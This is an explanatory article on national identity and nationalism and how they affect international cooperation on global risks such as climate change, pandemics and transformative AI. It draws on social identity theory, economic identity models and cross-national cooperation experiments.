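# National identity, nationalism and cooperation on global risks

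## What national identity is, and why global risks require cooperation between nations

National identity is a person's sense of belonging to a nation. A nation is a large group of people who believe they share a history and usually a homeland, and who want some control over their own affairs. Historians and philosophers have long argued about where nations came from and what their members owe one another. Social psychologists, who came to the subject later, measure how much membership matters to people and how it changes the way they treat outsiders.

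National identity matters for global risks because infections, greenhouse gases and the effects of powerful AI cross borders, while the authority to tax, regulate and spend against them belongs almost entirely to national governments. Governments that are accountable to the public answer to people who mostly care more about their compatriots than about foreigners. That loyalty need not be an obstacle, because it is also part of why people are willing to pay to help strangers, at least those in their own country.

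### Nation, state and citizenship

A state is a political organisation with authority over a territory. A nation is a group of people, and it may or may not have a state. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nationalism gives the Iroquois, a Native American people, as an example of a nation without the political authority of a state. Citizenship is a legal status that a state grants, and a person can hold a passport while feeling very little about the country that issued it. *Can Social Identity Theory Address the Measurement Tangle* (Mader and Mußotter, 2025) treats this gap between legal status and feeling as basic to measuring national identity. Knowing that one is Belgian, feeling attached to Belgium and thinking well of Belgium are also different things, and one can be present without the others.

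Writers disagree about what makes a group a nation. In an 1882 lecture, the French writer Ernest Renan proposed two conditions: a common stock of memories and a present wish to go on living together. He considered race, language and religion inessential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Nationalism*, objects that these conditions are too broad, because the Amish meet both without being a nation. It adds that members of a nation must also believe that something politically relevant separates them from their neighbours, and that this belief cannot be wholly false. People fight over which groups are nations because nationhood supports a claim to self-government. For example, Ukraine and the Russian government dispute whether Ukrainians are a separate nation.

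Nationalism as a political doctrine builds on that claim. In its strict form, it holds that nation and state should coincide. Looser versions require only that each nation govern itself in some way, perhaps inside a federation. The doctrine is about how the world should be organised, whereas national identification is the degree to which a person counts membership of the nation as part of who they are, so someone can feel intensely Scottish and still vote against Scottish independence.

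### Where nations come from

Most scholars of nationalism think nations are fairly new, although most nations' members think of their own as old. Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, argued that industrial economies need workers who can move between jobs and retrain, which requires a common language and common schooling, and that the resulting standardised culture gave rise to nations. Benedict Anderson put more weight on printing. Books and newspapers in everyday languages let people picture a community of readers like themselves, and Anderson called nations "imagined communities" because even in the smallest of them most members will never meet. Anthony Smith, a sociologist, agreed that nations in their present form are modern, but held that many grew around much older ethnic groups, whose myths and memories limited what later nation-builders could invent.

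The disagreement bears on whether national identity can change. If Gellner and Anderson are right that institutions made nations within a few generations, other institutions could in principle make larger communities. This would be harder if Smith is right that institutions must build on existing myths and memories, because a would-be European or global community has far fewer of these than France had. Both camps still agree that people learn national identity, and neither gives any reason to think that an individual can drop it at will.

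### Social identity theory and the minimal group experiments

The standard psychological account of why group membership matters is social identity theory. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) defined social identity as the parts of a person's self-image that come from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. They assumed that people want to think well of themselves, that groups have good or bad associations that extend to their members, and that people judge a group by comparing it with particular other groups on qualities they value. If so, people will want their own group to compare favorably. When it doesn't, they can try to join a better-regarded group or raise the standing of their own.

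People can rarely gain a more positive social identity by leaving their nation. Few emigrate, and Tajfel and Turner observed that in an intense conflict, crossing to the other side makes a person a traitor. The main alternative is to raise the standing of the nation itself. People compare their nation with others that seem similar, close or relevant at the moment, so a rival power matters more than a distant small state.

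The theory grew out of the minimal group experiments. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure that Henri Tajfel and colleagues used in 1971. The experimenters asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then privately told each participant which group he or she belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group, but they had assigned the groups at random. Nobody knew who else was in which group, and the groups never met and had no history or reason for conflict. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other anonymous participants by choosing from a printed set of options.

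Participants chose between options that served different motives. For example, one option might give 12 points to a member of the participant's own group and 14 to an outsider, while another gives 8 to the member and 3 to the outsider. The first option gives more points to the participant's group and more in total, but only the second puts the group ahead. Tajfel and Turner reported that participants cared more about the size of this lead than about how many points their own group received, although fairness also influenced their choices.

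The teenagers may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the sessions showed no common idea of how to behave, and that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis. They added that if a mere hint of groups is enough to make people compete, rather than, say, work together to get as much money as possible from the experimenters, then that readiness to compete itself needs explaining. This is a decent reply, but Tajfel had hedged it with "at least in our culture", and for decades most participants were students in rich Western countries.

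*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) provides better evidence on that point. In the study, 1,850 people chose between keeping the most for themselves and giving up a little so that another player gained more. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. The bias appeared in every country, but its size varied widely, and it was larger where government was less effective. To make the groups matter, the researchers first had participants compete for a bonus against a member of the other group, so the groups were not purely minimal.

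A more awkward challenge is that the original experiments may have measured a response to similarity as well as to group membership, since members of the Klee group shared both a label and, apparently, a taste in paintings. In *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) removed the groups and told participants only whether one other person had made the same choice as they had, or had got the same result from a coin flip. Across seven experiments with more than 1,400 people, participants still favoured the person who matched them, and in the three experiments with the simplest measure they awarded that person 43.1% more money.

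So some of what psychologists had credited to group identity, though probably not all of it, may be a reaction to similarity. In an experiment Michael Billig and Tajfel published in 1973, openly random group labels produced more discrimination than similarity without groups did. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, also cautions that the newer results do not make group division unimportant. The two explanations are hard to separate for nations, since compatriots usually resemble one another as well as belonging to the same group. But the difference matters in practice, because a new, wider group label would do little about favouritism that comes from similarity.

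Real nations also have flags, wars and shared taxes, which the laboratory groups lacked. A meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise, found that favouritism grew when experimenters gave members a sense of common fate or primed norms of loyalty, and shrank when they stressed equality. But people can favour their own group without hating others. Mußotter (2023), in *On nation, homeland, and democracy*, points out that researchers often misread social identity theory as a theory of hostility, when it concerns the wish to be distinct and well regarded.

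### Patriotism, nationalism and collective narcissism

Two people can identify with their country equally strongly and want different things for it. Psychologists try to measure the difference with questionnaires. In the table below, the items on national identification and collective narcissism come from British samples in *A Small Price to Pay*. The items on patriotism and nationalism come from scales that the psychologists Kosterman and Feshbach developed in the United States in 1989. The item on supranational identity comes from the International Social Survey Programme, which uses the same questions in many countries.

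| Form of attachment | What it means | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| National identification | Counting membership of the nation as part of who one is | "Being a British person is an important part of my self-image" |
| Patriotism | Attachment to one's country, with no claim that it is superior | "I love my country" |
| Nationalism (psychological sense) | Believing that one's nation is superior and should come out ahead of others | "Other countries should make their governments as much like ours as possible" |
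| Collective narcissism | Believing that one's group is exceptional and that others deny it due recognition | "Britain deserves special treatment" |
| Supranational identity | Identifying with a group of nations, such as Europe | How close the respondent feels to their continent |
| Global identification | Identifying with humanity or the world community as a group | How close the respondent feels to people all over the world |

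Kosterman and Feshbach gave an initial 120 questionnaire items to 194 college students, 24 high-school students and 21 building contractors. They used factor analysis to find sets of items that people tend to answer alike. As Mußotter recounts, love of country (patriotism) and belief in its superiority (nationalism) formed separate sets, with a correlation of only 0.28 between them, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nationalism also correlated more strongly with support for nuclear armament (0.68) than patriotism did (0.18).

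That is a strong contrast, but 239 people in one country, most of them students, are weak evidence for a distinction that a whole field then adopted. The two concepts are also less distinct than they appear in these results. Feshbach had written two years earlier that nationalism includes love of country and adds power and superiority to it, which would make nationalists a kind of patriot. A second research tradition, which began in Germany with Blank and Schmidt, measures patriotism by pride in things like democratic institutions and social security, which is close to measuring support for democracy. Mader and Mußotter found that researchers have used the same question, how proud people are of their nationality, to measure nationalism, patriotism and national pride. A finding that "patriotism" helps or harms cooperation therefore means little without the wording of the survey questions.

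The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to defining patriotism as the decent kind of loyalty and nationalism as the nasty kind, because this hides how much the two have in common. Either can be modest, accepting that other peoples may love their countries too, or can permit harm to outsiders. Whether patriots are modest in practice is an empirical question.

*Collective narcissism and its social consequences* (Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and colleagues, 2009) introduced the concept of collective narcissism to try to explain aggression against other groups. Collective narcissism is marked by resentment. According to *Nationalism as collective narcissism* (2020), it centres on a need for others to acknowledge the nation's greatness, whereas the older idea of nationalism centres on a need to dominate other groups. A collective narcissist could in principle be content with a small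 country if foreigners admired it enough. The questionnaires blur this distinction a little. One of the British narcissism items, that the world would be much better if Britain had a major say in it, would fit well on a nationalism scale.

Still, collective narcissism differs from ordinary attachment to a nation. In one of the British samples, average agreement on a seven-point scale was 3.94 for national identification and only 2.37 for collective narcissism, so many people have the first without much of the second. The two attitudes overlap, but *Opposite associations of collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction with intergroup aggression* reviews studies that remove the overlap statistically. In those studies, collective narcissism goes with contempt for outsiders, while satisfaction with one's group goes with tolerance of them. These correlations involve only the part of each attitude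 that the other doesn't account for, and no one holds that part alone. They do suggest that a single scale from "weak" to "strong" national feeling would miss an important distinction.

A person can score high on both national pride and global identification, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. *National Pride*, a cross-national survey analysis, treats pride in one's country as compatible with being a "world citizen".

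### The problem that global risks pose

Economists study cooperation with a simple experiment, the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. If each of *n* players starts with *e*, player *i* contributes *c*, the contributions add up to *C*, and the experimenter multiplies them by *m*, then player *i* ends with

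*e* − *c* + (*m*/*n*) × *C*.

Suppose two countries have 10 units each, and the multiplier *m* is 1.5. If both contribute everything, the pot of 20 becomes 30 and each country ends with 15. If neither contributes, each keeps its 10. If only one contributes, the pot of 10 becomes 15, so the contributor ends with 7.5 and the other with 17.5. Each country does better by 2.5 units if it keeps its money, whatever the other does, but if both keep their money they end with 10 instead of 15. With two players and an all-or-nothing choice, this is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which each of two suspects gains by informing on the other, though both would be better off if both stayed silent. The same problem arises whenever *m* is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, *n*, because contributing then raises the group's total while reducing what the contributor ends up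 with.

Within a country, the government can use taxes to make people contribute to public goods, and a sense of common nationality makes it easier for them to accept taxes that mainly help others. No body above states has comparable power, so governments can supply global public goods only by agreement. These are benefits, such as a stable climate, that every country enjoys whether or not it helped pay for them.

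People's attachments affect whether they want their country to pay. Suppose people in the first country value a unit gained abroad at some fraction *w* of a unit gained at home. Paying costs them 2.5 units on balance and brings the other country 7.5, so they should want to pay if *w* is above one third. With ten countries and the same multiplier, the threshold rises to about 0.63 because the payer recovers less of the money. Now suppose they care about their lead over the other country, like the teenagers who picked the larger gap. Paying shrinks that lead by 10 units, so even a very good bargain can seem like a loss to them.

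Goodwill towards foreigners is one of several things that can lead countries to act on global risks. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish its absence, and treaties can add inspections and penalties. Sometimes a country gains enough from a project to pay for it alone. However, these remedies also need domestic support, and how well they work varies across the three risks.

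Climate change is the closest to the textbook public goods game. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, there are many contributors, and much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people not yet born. No country can limit warming enough on its own, but the others can still succeed if any one refuses to take part.

Pandemics combine several cooperation problems. Containing an outbreak depends heavily on the country that does it worst, since an infection that escapes there reaches everyone else. Vaccines and respirators are not public goods, because a dose given in one country is unavailable to another. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup describe how Western countries in the COVID-19 pandemic secured supplies for their own populations first and distributed vaccines to developing countries only afterwards. Still, self-interest gives countries more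 reason to cooperate on pandemics than on climate change, because suppressing a disease abroad protects people at home within months.

Transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution, resembles a pandemic in that one careless developer might be enough to harm everyone. Few countries can build it, which should make bargaining easier. But a government that slows its own developers for safety may give a rival a lasting advantage, so the fear of falling behind is about security, whereas in the climate case it is mostly about trade and pride. It is also less clear that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If both governments believed that a reckless race would probably end in disaster even for the winner, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and the obstacle would be distrust. If each believed it could win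 safely, or that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, it would be tempted to race even if it fully trusted the other to hold back.

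## How identifying with a nation changes what a person prefers

Whether people want their country to pay for a global public good depends partly on how much they value gains abroad compared with gains at home. Some economists have tried to explain how people weigh the two by adding group membership to the utility function, the formula they use to rank outcomes by how much a person prefers them. The usual formula includes a person's own income and consumption. If it also includes membership in a nation, a person can be worse off when their country loses a war or a World Cup, even if the loss costs them no money.

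### Shayo's model

The version that fits nations best comes from Moses Shayo, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy* (Shayo, 2009) condenses the findings of social psychologists into a short formula. Someone who identifies with a group has utility

*U* = *V* + γ*S* − β*d*².

*V* is the material payoff, meaning money and whatever else the person would want if groups meant nothing to them. *S* is group status, meaning how well people think the group is doing or how highly they regard it, and γ (gamma) is how much the person cares about that status. *d* is perceived distance, or how different the person feels from the group's typical member, and β (beta) is how much that difference bothers them. Because the formula squares the distance, feeling twice as different makes the penalty four times as large.

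Status and distance each have several components. In *International integration and social identity*, Abramson and Shayo (2022) extend the model to unions of countries. They divide a country's status into its members' material payoffs and everything else, such as history, cultural influence and prestige. They suspect that for many years history contributed more to the status of Germany and Britain than economic performance did. Distance is the sum of differences in things like language, culture and the policies that suit a person, and each difference counts for more when people pay attention to it. A war can therefore make compatriots feel closer even if the differences between them stay the same.

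The formula describes what people want if they already identify with a nation. They gain when the nation does well, and they will give something up to help it or to be more like their compatriots. The formula also predicts which group people will identify with, because Shayo assumes that they settle on whichever of their groups gives them the most utility. They needn't do this consciously. In an earlier theory, *Economics and Identity*, Akerlof and Kranton (2000) borrow a comparison from the economist Amartya Sen: light doesn't know that it is minimising distance, but behaves as if it did.

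A person can also identify with a larger group without giving up the smaller one. In the model, a person who identifies with Europe puts some weight on Europe's success and may still care about Britain's. When Abramson and Shayo surveyed English voters before the Brexit referendum, about 25% saw themselves as both British and European, 70% as British only, and roughly 1% as European only.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that γ is above zero. Klor and Shayo (2010), in *Social Identity and Preferences over Redistribution*, recruited people from two real groups, gave them incomes at random and had them vote on a tax rate. A significant share voted for the rate that helped their group even though another rate would have left them personally with more money, as long as the sacrifice was not too large.

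### Choosing between the nation and the world

Suppose a woman can identify with her nation or with humanity as a whole, and set both γ and β at 1. Her nation has a status of 5 and the world has 4.5. She feels a distance of 1 from the typical member of her nation and 1.5 from the typical human being. Her material payoff is the same in either case, so it drops out of the comparison:

- Nation: 5 − 1² = 4
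- World: 4.5 − 1.5² = 2.25

She identifies with the nation, by a margin of 1.75. Status accounts for only 0.5 of that margin and distance for the other 1.25.

If nothing else changed, she would prefer the world only if her nation's status fell below 3.25 or her distance from the world fell below about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The second is a demanding condition, because she would have to feel closer to the typical human being than to the typical compatriot. If she felt equally close to both, at a distance of 1, the world would yield 3.5 and she would still prefer the nation because of its higher status. Changing how much she cares about status or similarity in general would not change her preference either, because the nation is ahead on both.

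The numbers are invented, so the thresholds are not estimates. But the example shows why telling people that all humans are alike may do less than hoped to make them identify with humanity, even if they believe it. If status works this way, people in successful and admired countries have the least reason to identify with the world, yet those countries tend to have the most money to spend on global risks.

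Someone whose country loses status can turn to another group or try to win the status back. Tajfel and Turner expected people to try to win it back when leaving the group is hard. Both responses raise *U*, so we can't predict from the formula which will come first unless we also know what the person would have to give up for each.

### Why poor people might identify more with the nation

Shayo built the model to study taxes. Poor voters would gain from redistribution, yet in many democracies they do not demand much of it. Here the alternative to the nation is social class, and the same arithmetic applies. In this example, identifying with the nation is still worth 4 to everyone. The poor as a class have a status of 2, the rich have a status of 7, and each person is at a distance of 0.5 from their own class. A poor person then gets 1.75 from identifying with the poor, so they do better identifying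 with the nation. A rich person gets 6.75 from identifying with the rich, so they do worse identifying with the nation. National identification lets poor people share in the standing of a group that includes the rich and may also have a glorious history.

A poor person who identifies with the nation also cares about the losses of rich compatriots and any waste that taxation causes, so they want less redistribution than a poor person who identifies with their class. Less redistribution keeps the status of the poor low, which keeps identifying with the nation attractive. Shayo calls this a social identity equilibrium, in which identities and policies support each other. Other things could also reduce redistribution in the model. National eminence makes the nation a better source of pride, and diversity among the poor makes each poor person less similar to the rest of their class. A threat to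 the nation can also draw attention to what compatriots have in common.

Shayo cites three patterns in modern democracies as evidence. The poor are more likely than the rich to identify with the nation, people who identify with the nation tend to support redistribution less, and countries where more people do so redistribute less. These are correlations, and the difference between rich and poor may have little to do with status. Richer people have usually had more schooling and travelled more, so they may feel less distant from foreigners.

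*Social Identity and Economic Policy* (Shayo 2020) uses the same model to argue that inequality can strengthen nationalism. In Africa, however, people who report higher inequality tend to identify less with their nation relative to their ethnic group, according to *Inequality and Social Identity*, which uses several rounds of the Afrobarometer survey. The two results can be reconciled, because the alternative to the nation here is an ethnic group, which can have rich members of its own. A poor person therefore need not identify with the nation to share in the standing of the rich. But the survey evidence does mean that inequality does not push people towards the nation everywhere, and that the prediction depends on which other groups they can identify with.

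### What identification does to a contribution

In the public goods game between two countries, with one citizen in each and the same multiplier of 1.5, a citizen who puts 1 unit into the pot gets back 0.75 and so loses 0.25. The other citizen gains 0.75, so together they are 0.5 better off.

How the giver judges this depends on what she counts as her group's success. The table leaves out distance, which her gift doesn't change.

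| What she values besides her own payoff | How her gift changes it | Her total gain or loss | When she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of both payoffs | +0.5 | −0.25 + 0.5γ | If γ is above 0.5 |
| Her nation's own payoff | −0.25 | −0.25 − 0.25γ | Never |
| Her nation's lead over the other | −1 | −0.25 − γ | Never |

If she identifies with the two countries together, a moderate γ is enough. At γ = 0.5, she values a unit for the other citizen one third as much as a unit for herself, which matches the earlier threshold for *w*.

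If she identifies with her nation and wants it to do well, no value of γ will make her give, and a higher γ makes giving less attractive to her. She doesn't have to bear the foreigner any ill will, because the foreigner's gain just doesn't count in her preferences. If she instead wants her nation to be ahead, the foreigner's gain counts against the gift, and at γ = 1 her total loss is 1.25 rather than 0.5.

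If both citizens belonged to the same nation, the woman who identifies with it would count the whole 0.5 as her group's gain and would give whenever γ was above 0.5. A strong γ therefore leads her to give to someone from her own nation but keeps her from giving to a foreigner, solely because the foreigner is outside her group.

The result also depends on whether people care about a group's total payoff or its average. Abramson and Shayo use the average, so the joint gain counts for only half as much and γ has to be above 1. The choice matters little with one citizen in each country, but a great deal with millions. One person's donation hardly changes humanity's average payoff, so someone who cares about the average has almost no reason to donate alone. They could still vote for a policy under which all their compatriots pay, because that would change the average noticeably. If people do care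 about the average, their small private donations are a poor guide to what they would support as voters.

### Being well off and being ahead

Governments usually bargain over deals in which both sides give something up. For such deals, it matters a lot whether people care about their nation's absolute status (how well it is doing) or its relative status (how well it is doing compared with others).

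If both citizens put 1 unit into the pot, each ends up 0.5 better off. Someone who cares about absolute national status is happy with this. So is someone who cares about her nation's lead, since the lead stays the same and she is richer. Suppose a different deal gives her own country 0.5 and the other country 1.5. The absolute type still accepts, but the relative type refuses if γ is above 0.5, because her nation's lead shrinks by 1. The relative type would even give up 0.25 to make the other country lose 1 if γ is above one third, because this increases the lead by 0.75.

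A treaty that makes each side's contribution conditional on the other's can win over people who want their country to prosper, without changing whom they identify with. To win over people who want their country to be ahead of others, the gains must also be fairly even, or at least look even. Psychological nationalism resembles wanting one's country to be ahead, while patriotism is closer to wanting it to prosper, though Mußotter's work suggests that people rarely fit neatly into one group or the other.

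The two versions of the model define status differently. In the 2009 article, a group's status depends on comparison with other groups, in keeping with social identity theory. In the 2022 article, a country's status depends on its own payoff plus a fixed amount for its history and prestige, so another country's success does not reduce it. The teenagers who gave up points for a larger lead in the minimal group experiments behaved as if status were relative, but they had only one other group to compare themselves with. Few Norwegians are likely to care how far Norway is ahead of Peru. It seems more likely that people care about relative status when they think about a rival and about absolute status the rest of the time. If so, the same person would be easy to satisfy in one negotiation and very hard to satisfy in another. Some models of AI races include a related quantity, enmity, which is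 how much worse a competitor considers a rival's safe success than its own.

Relative status also makes it harder to identify with humanity, because there is no obvious group to compare humanity with. People could perhaps compare humanity with its own past, but social identity theory describes comparisons between groups.

### Group norms and beliefs about oneself

In Shayo's model a loyal citizen mostly cares about how the nation fares, while Akerlof and Kranton put more weight on how its members behave. In their model, a person's utility depends on their own actions, other people's actions and their self-image. Self-image depends on which social categories the person belongs to and their status, how well the person matches each category's ideal, and whether people follow its "prescriptions", the rules for how members should act. Breaking a prescription causes anxiety and discomfort even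 if nobody punishes it.

Akerlof and Kranton give the example of graduates who donate to the university they attended rather than looking for the one where the money would do the most good. They also argue that other people's behaviour can threaten a person's identity, as when a man in a dress makes other men feel less masculine. The national equivalent might be a footballer who kneels during the anthem. This costs the spectators no money and may not affect the country's standing, yet some of them will be furious. It is hard to explain their anger with a formula that contains only payoffs, status and distance.

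Whether identifying with a nation makes people more willing to cooperate with other countries depends a good deal on the nation's norms. If Danes believe that a good Dane is generous with foreign aid, stronger identification with Denmark should make them more willing to pay for it, even when Denmark gets little in return. It should make them less willing if they believe that a good Dane looks after Danes first. Norms can also change, and some people have an interest in changing them. Akerlof and Kranton mention Marlboro's cigarette advertising as an attempt to do so, and politicians have at least as much reason to try.

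The two theories overlap, since acting like a typical compatriot reduces perceived distance in Shayo's model. In their survey of the field, *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, Bisin and Verdier (2026) place both theories in the same family and contrast them with the work of the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who treat identity as a matter of belief. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, people care about their deep values but don't fully know what these are, and they act partly to show themselves and others what kind of person they are.

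In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) review experiments in which people protect a valued self-image by avoiding information, remembering selectively or finding excuses. For example, a patriot could keep a high opinion of his country by not reading about its colonial wars. They also cover moral licensing, where people feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. Someone who likes to think of herself as a citizen of the world could sign a climate petition and then vote against a fuel tax with an easier conscience.

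The theories predict different behavior when a contribution would not change the outcome. Suppose a foundation has promised to cover any shortfall in a vaccine donation. People who care only about the outcome have no reason to add their own money. People who think members of their nation ought to give will still give. Those who want to prove something to themselves will give if the gift costs enough to be convincing, and may lose interest if the government makes it compulsory. Most people probably have some of each motive, and a survey question about support for foreign aid would not show which motive was behind an answer.

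None of these theories explains where the groups and norms come from. Bisin and Verdier note that they usually take such things as given, and their own approach asks how identities pass between generations. In the simplest version, parents of type *i* choose how hard to work at passing on their identity, and a child who doesn't take it up copies a random adult. Parents in a minority work harder, because a child left alone would probably copy the majority. The share of the population with identity *i* eventually settles at

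*q*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ / (*D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ),

where *D* is how much parents of each type mind their child ending up with the other identity. If nationally minded parents minded twice as much as cosmopolitan ones, two thirds of the population would end up nationally minded, whatever share they had at the start, as long as both types existed. This depends heavily on how children learn. In a variant where a child takes up the parents' identity only after meeting someone else who shares it, one identity can take over completely.

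### Measuring status and distance

Shayo's model is useful only if researchers can measure status and distance without relying on the choices that status and distance are meant to explain. Otherwise, saying that people identify with their nation because it has high status adds little to saying that they identify with it. The risk of circular reasoning is greater because Abramson and Shayo regard identity as part of a person's preferences, which choices reveal, and consider these preferences more fundamental than survey answers.

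The best attempt to avoid this circularity concerns religion and ethnicity in India. *How Do We Choose Our Identity?* (Atkin, Colson-Sihra and Shayo, 2019) infers identities from what people ate, using about 350,000 household surveys from 1987 to 2000. A Hindu from Gujarat cannot choose to be Muslim or Tamil, but she can identify more as a Hindu or more as a Gujarati, and the two identities go with different diets. The paper measures a religious group's status by the economic returns to the occupations in which its members were over-represented. When those returns rose, households kept more closely to their religion's food rules. Because the measure of status did not depend on diet, the results could have contradicted the theory.

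One study used outbreaks of violence between Hindus and Muslims to test what happens when people pay more attention to religion. As tensions rose, Hindus became more likely to avoid beef and Muslims more likely to avoid pork. But Muslims also ate more beef and Hindus ate more pork, which is harder to explain if people were just becoming more devout. It would make sense if they were moving from an ethnic identity to a religious one, because most regional cuisines contain little of either meat, while each religion forbids only one of them to most of its members. The effect faded after about nine months.

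Prices mattered more than riots, and households moved away from their religion's typical diet when it became expensive compared with that of their ethnic group. Atkin and colleagues concluded in the 2019 version of their study that economic costs "appear to play a dominant role" in the choice of identity. In the version published in 2021, they say more cautiously that these costs "also play an important role". Shayo's original formula has no separate term for the cost of living up to an identity, although such costs would reduce *V*. They could also affect global identification, because fewer people may want to be good citizens of the world if that means flying less and paying more for petrol.

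The later version also reports that the estimated changes in identity went together with changes in the vote shares of ethnic and religious parties, so the diets seem to have been related to politics. But households may also keep food rules because doing so helps them find work or customers in their community, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate that benefit from a psychological one.

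It would be hard to repeat this for nations. Pay captures only the economic part of status, and Abramson and Shayo think that history and prestige may well matter more for a country. They propose measures of the status of European countries in 1999, but a researcher who could freely set the value of a country's history could make the model fit almost anything. Distance leaves even more room for adjustment, because researchers have to decide which differences count and how much. A defender of the model can explain the African survey result by saying that inequality made the typical compatriot seem more distant. If inequality had gone with stronger national identification, the same defender could have said that it lowered the status of the poor and made the nation more attractive. To rule out either explanation, researchers would have to measure status and distance before and after inequality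 changed.

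## Experiments on cooperation with compatriots and foreigners

Researchers can study how much people care about foreigners, without first measuring status or distance, by giving participants something to share and telling them where the other person comes from. Several teams have done this with thousands of people at a time. On average, people almost everywhere treat compatriots better than foreigners. It is less clear whether they treat all foreigners alike, and whether they favour compatriots because they care more about them or because they expect more from them.

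### A prisoner's dilemma in 42 nations

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 18,411 people, recruited through online survey panels in December 2018. The 42 nations hold about 73% of the world's population. Each participant started with 10 units and chose how many to give to a partner, who received double that amount and faced the same choice. As in the earlier game between two countries, both gained if both gave everything, but giving always cost the giver money. Giving made sense only for someone who valued a unit for the partner at more than half a unit for themselves, or who had another reason to give, such as a sense of fairness.

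Participants made 12 of these decisions, each with a different partner, and never learned what their partners had done. Four partners were compatriots, four came from other nations on a list of 16, and the researchers gave no nationality for the remaining four. The stakes were small, since all 10 units together were worth about 25 minutes' pay at the national average wage. For most participants the money was hypothetical. The researchers paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland real money, and these participants did not differ significantly from those playing for hypothetical money in how much they gave or how much they favoured compatriots.

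On average, participants gave away 41% of their units. They gave compatriots 0.22 standard deviations more than they gave other partners, which is a fairly small gap. Gifts in the researchers' pilot study had a standard deviation of about 3.4 units, so if the main experiment was similar, the gap was roughly three quarters of a unit, or two minutes' pay. Participants gave foreigners about as much as they gave partners of unknown nationality, which suggests that they were giving compatriots extra rather than giving foreigners less. Romano and colleagues therefore pooled foreigners with unknown partners when they measured the bias.

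Participants varied widely around this average. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* includes a reanalysis of the same data, in which 48% of participants gave more to compatriots, 32% gave more to the other partners and 20% treated both alike. Some of the 32% probably had no preference for outsiders, since anyone who varied their gifts at random over 12 decisions would end up favouring one group or the other. Even so, many participants showed no sign of favouring their own nation.

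The bias was positive in all 42 nations and statistically significant in 39. It ranged from 0.05 standard deviations in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, and was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. Romano and colleagues found no relationship between the bias and the rule of law, religiosity or infectious disease. Some theorists had expected a weaker bias where the rule of law is strong, because people there can deal with strangers at less risk. Culture and history seemed to matter more for how generous people were to partners in general than for the bias. Japanese participants gave away 34% of their units and Bolivians 49%, and gifts were larger in countries where people form new relationships easily.

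The researchers found no evidence that culturally distant pairs of nations differed more in the size of their bias towards compatriots than culturally close pairs did. Egyptians and Swedes may therefore favour compatriots to a similar degree despite their different cultures. This result does not show whether Swedes treat Egyptians worse than they treat Norwegians.

A companion paper, *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations* (2021), used the same experiment to compare the political left with the right. People on the left gave slightly more to everyone and favoured compatriots slightly less, but the correlations were only 0.03 and −0.02, so ideology accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation between people in either. Its link with national parochialism was significant in just six nations, and was stronger in rich, well-governed ones. Being on the left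 was more closely correlated, at 0.11, with saying that one identifies with the world as a whole. People on the left who say this may still treat foreigners much as conservatives do, at least when only a few minutes' pay is involved.

### Differences between foreigners

Other experimenters have found that people treat some foreigners much better than others. Dorrough and Glöckner (2016), in *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation*, had people in Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States play prisoner's dilemmas in which they knew only each other's nationality. According to the Max Planck Society's *Clichés about nations govern our actions*, the 1,200 participants often expected the Japanese to be very cooperative and Israelis much less so. But Israelis were quite willing to share and the Japanese were not, probably because the Japanese expected little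 from others. People in different countries held much the same stereotypes, which correlated negatively with how the nationalities behaved.

Participants acted on these expectations, but they also favoured compatriots and people from poorer countries in ways the expectations did not explain. Indian and Mexican partners received more than participants expected of them. Geographic distance between countries made no difference.

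*Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, published by Clemens, Orifici and colleagues in November 2025, reports a larger study in which 6,182 people divided real money between themselves and recipients from 25 nations, including their own. Each participant made six choices for every nationality, each time picking from nine possible divisions. The researchers converted the choices into an angle, which is 45 degrees if a person gives as much as they keep and lower if they keep more. People gave more to recipients from culturally similar nations and less to those whose country was in conflict with their own. Participants from wealthy nations were especially generous to people from poorer ones. According to the University of Cologne's *People like to share*, people were most generous overall to recipients from Ghana and Kenya and least generous to those from the United States and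 China.

The differences can be large. Froehlich, Dorrough and colleagues used the same kind of task in ten nations in 2018 (*Similarity Predicts Cross-National Social Preferences*). Germans averaged 29 degrees towards Swedes but only 20 towards Americans. About 9% of Germans were willing to lose money to make an American lose more, while 2% would do this to a Swede. So the wish to be ahead, which some teenagers showed in the minimal group experiments, also appears between nations, but in few people and mostly towards particular countries.

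Froehlich and colleagues also tested two opposing predictions about similarity. Social identity theory suggests people might be least generous to similar nations, because they most want to outdo those nations. The related self-categorization theory suggests people will be more generous to those who seem like themselves. The results favoured the second prediction, although the correlation between generosity and perceived similarity was a modest 0.11. Similarity mattered more to participants who identified strongly with their own nation, so strong identification seems to make people more selective about which foreigners they help.

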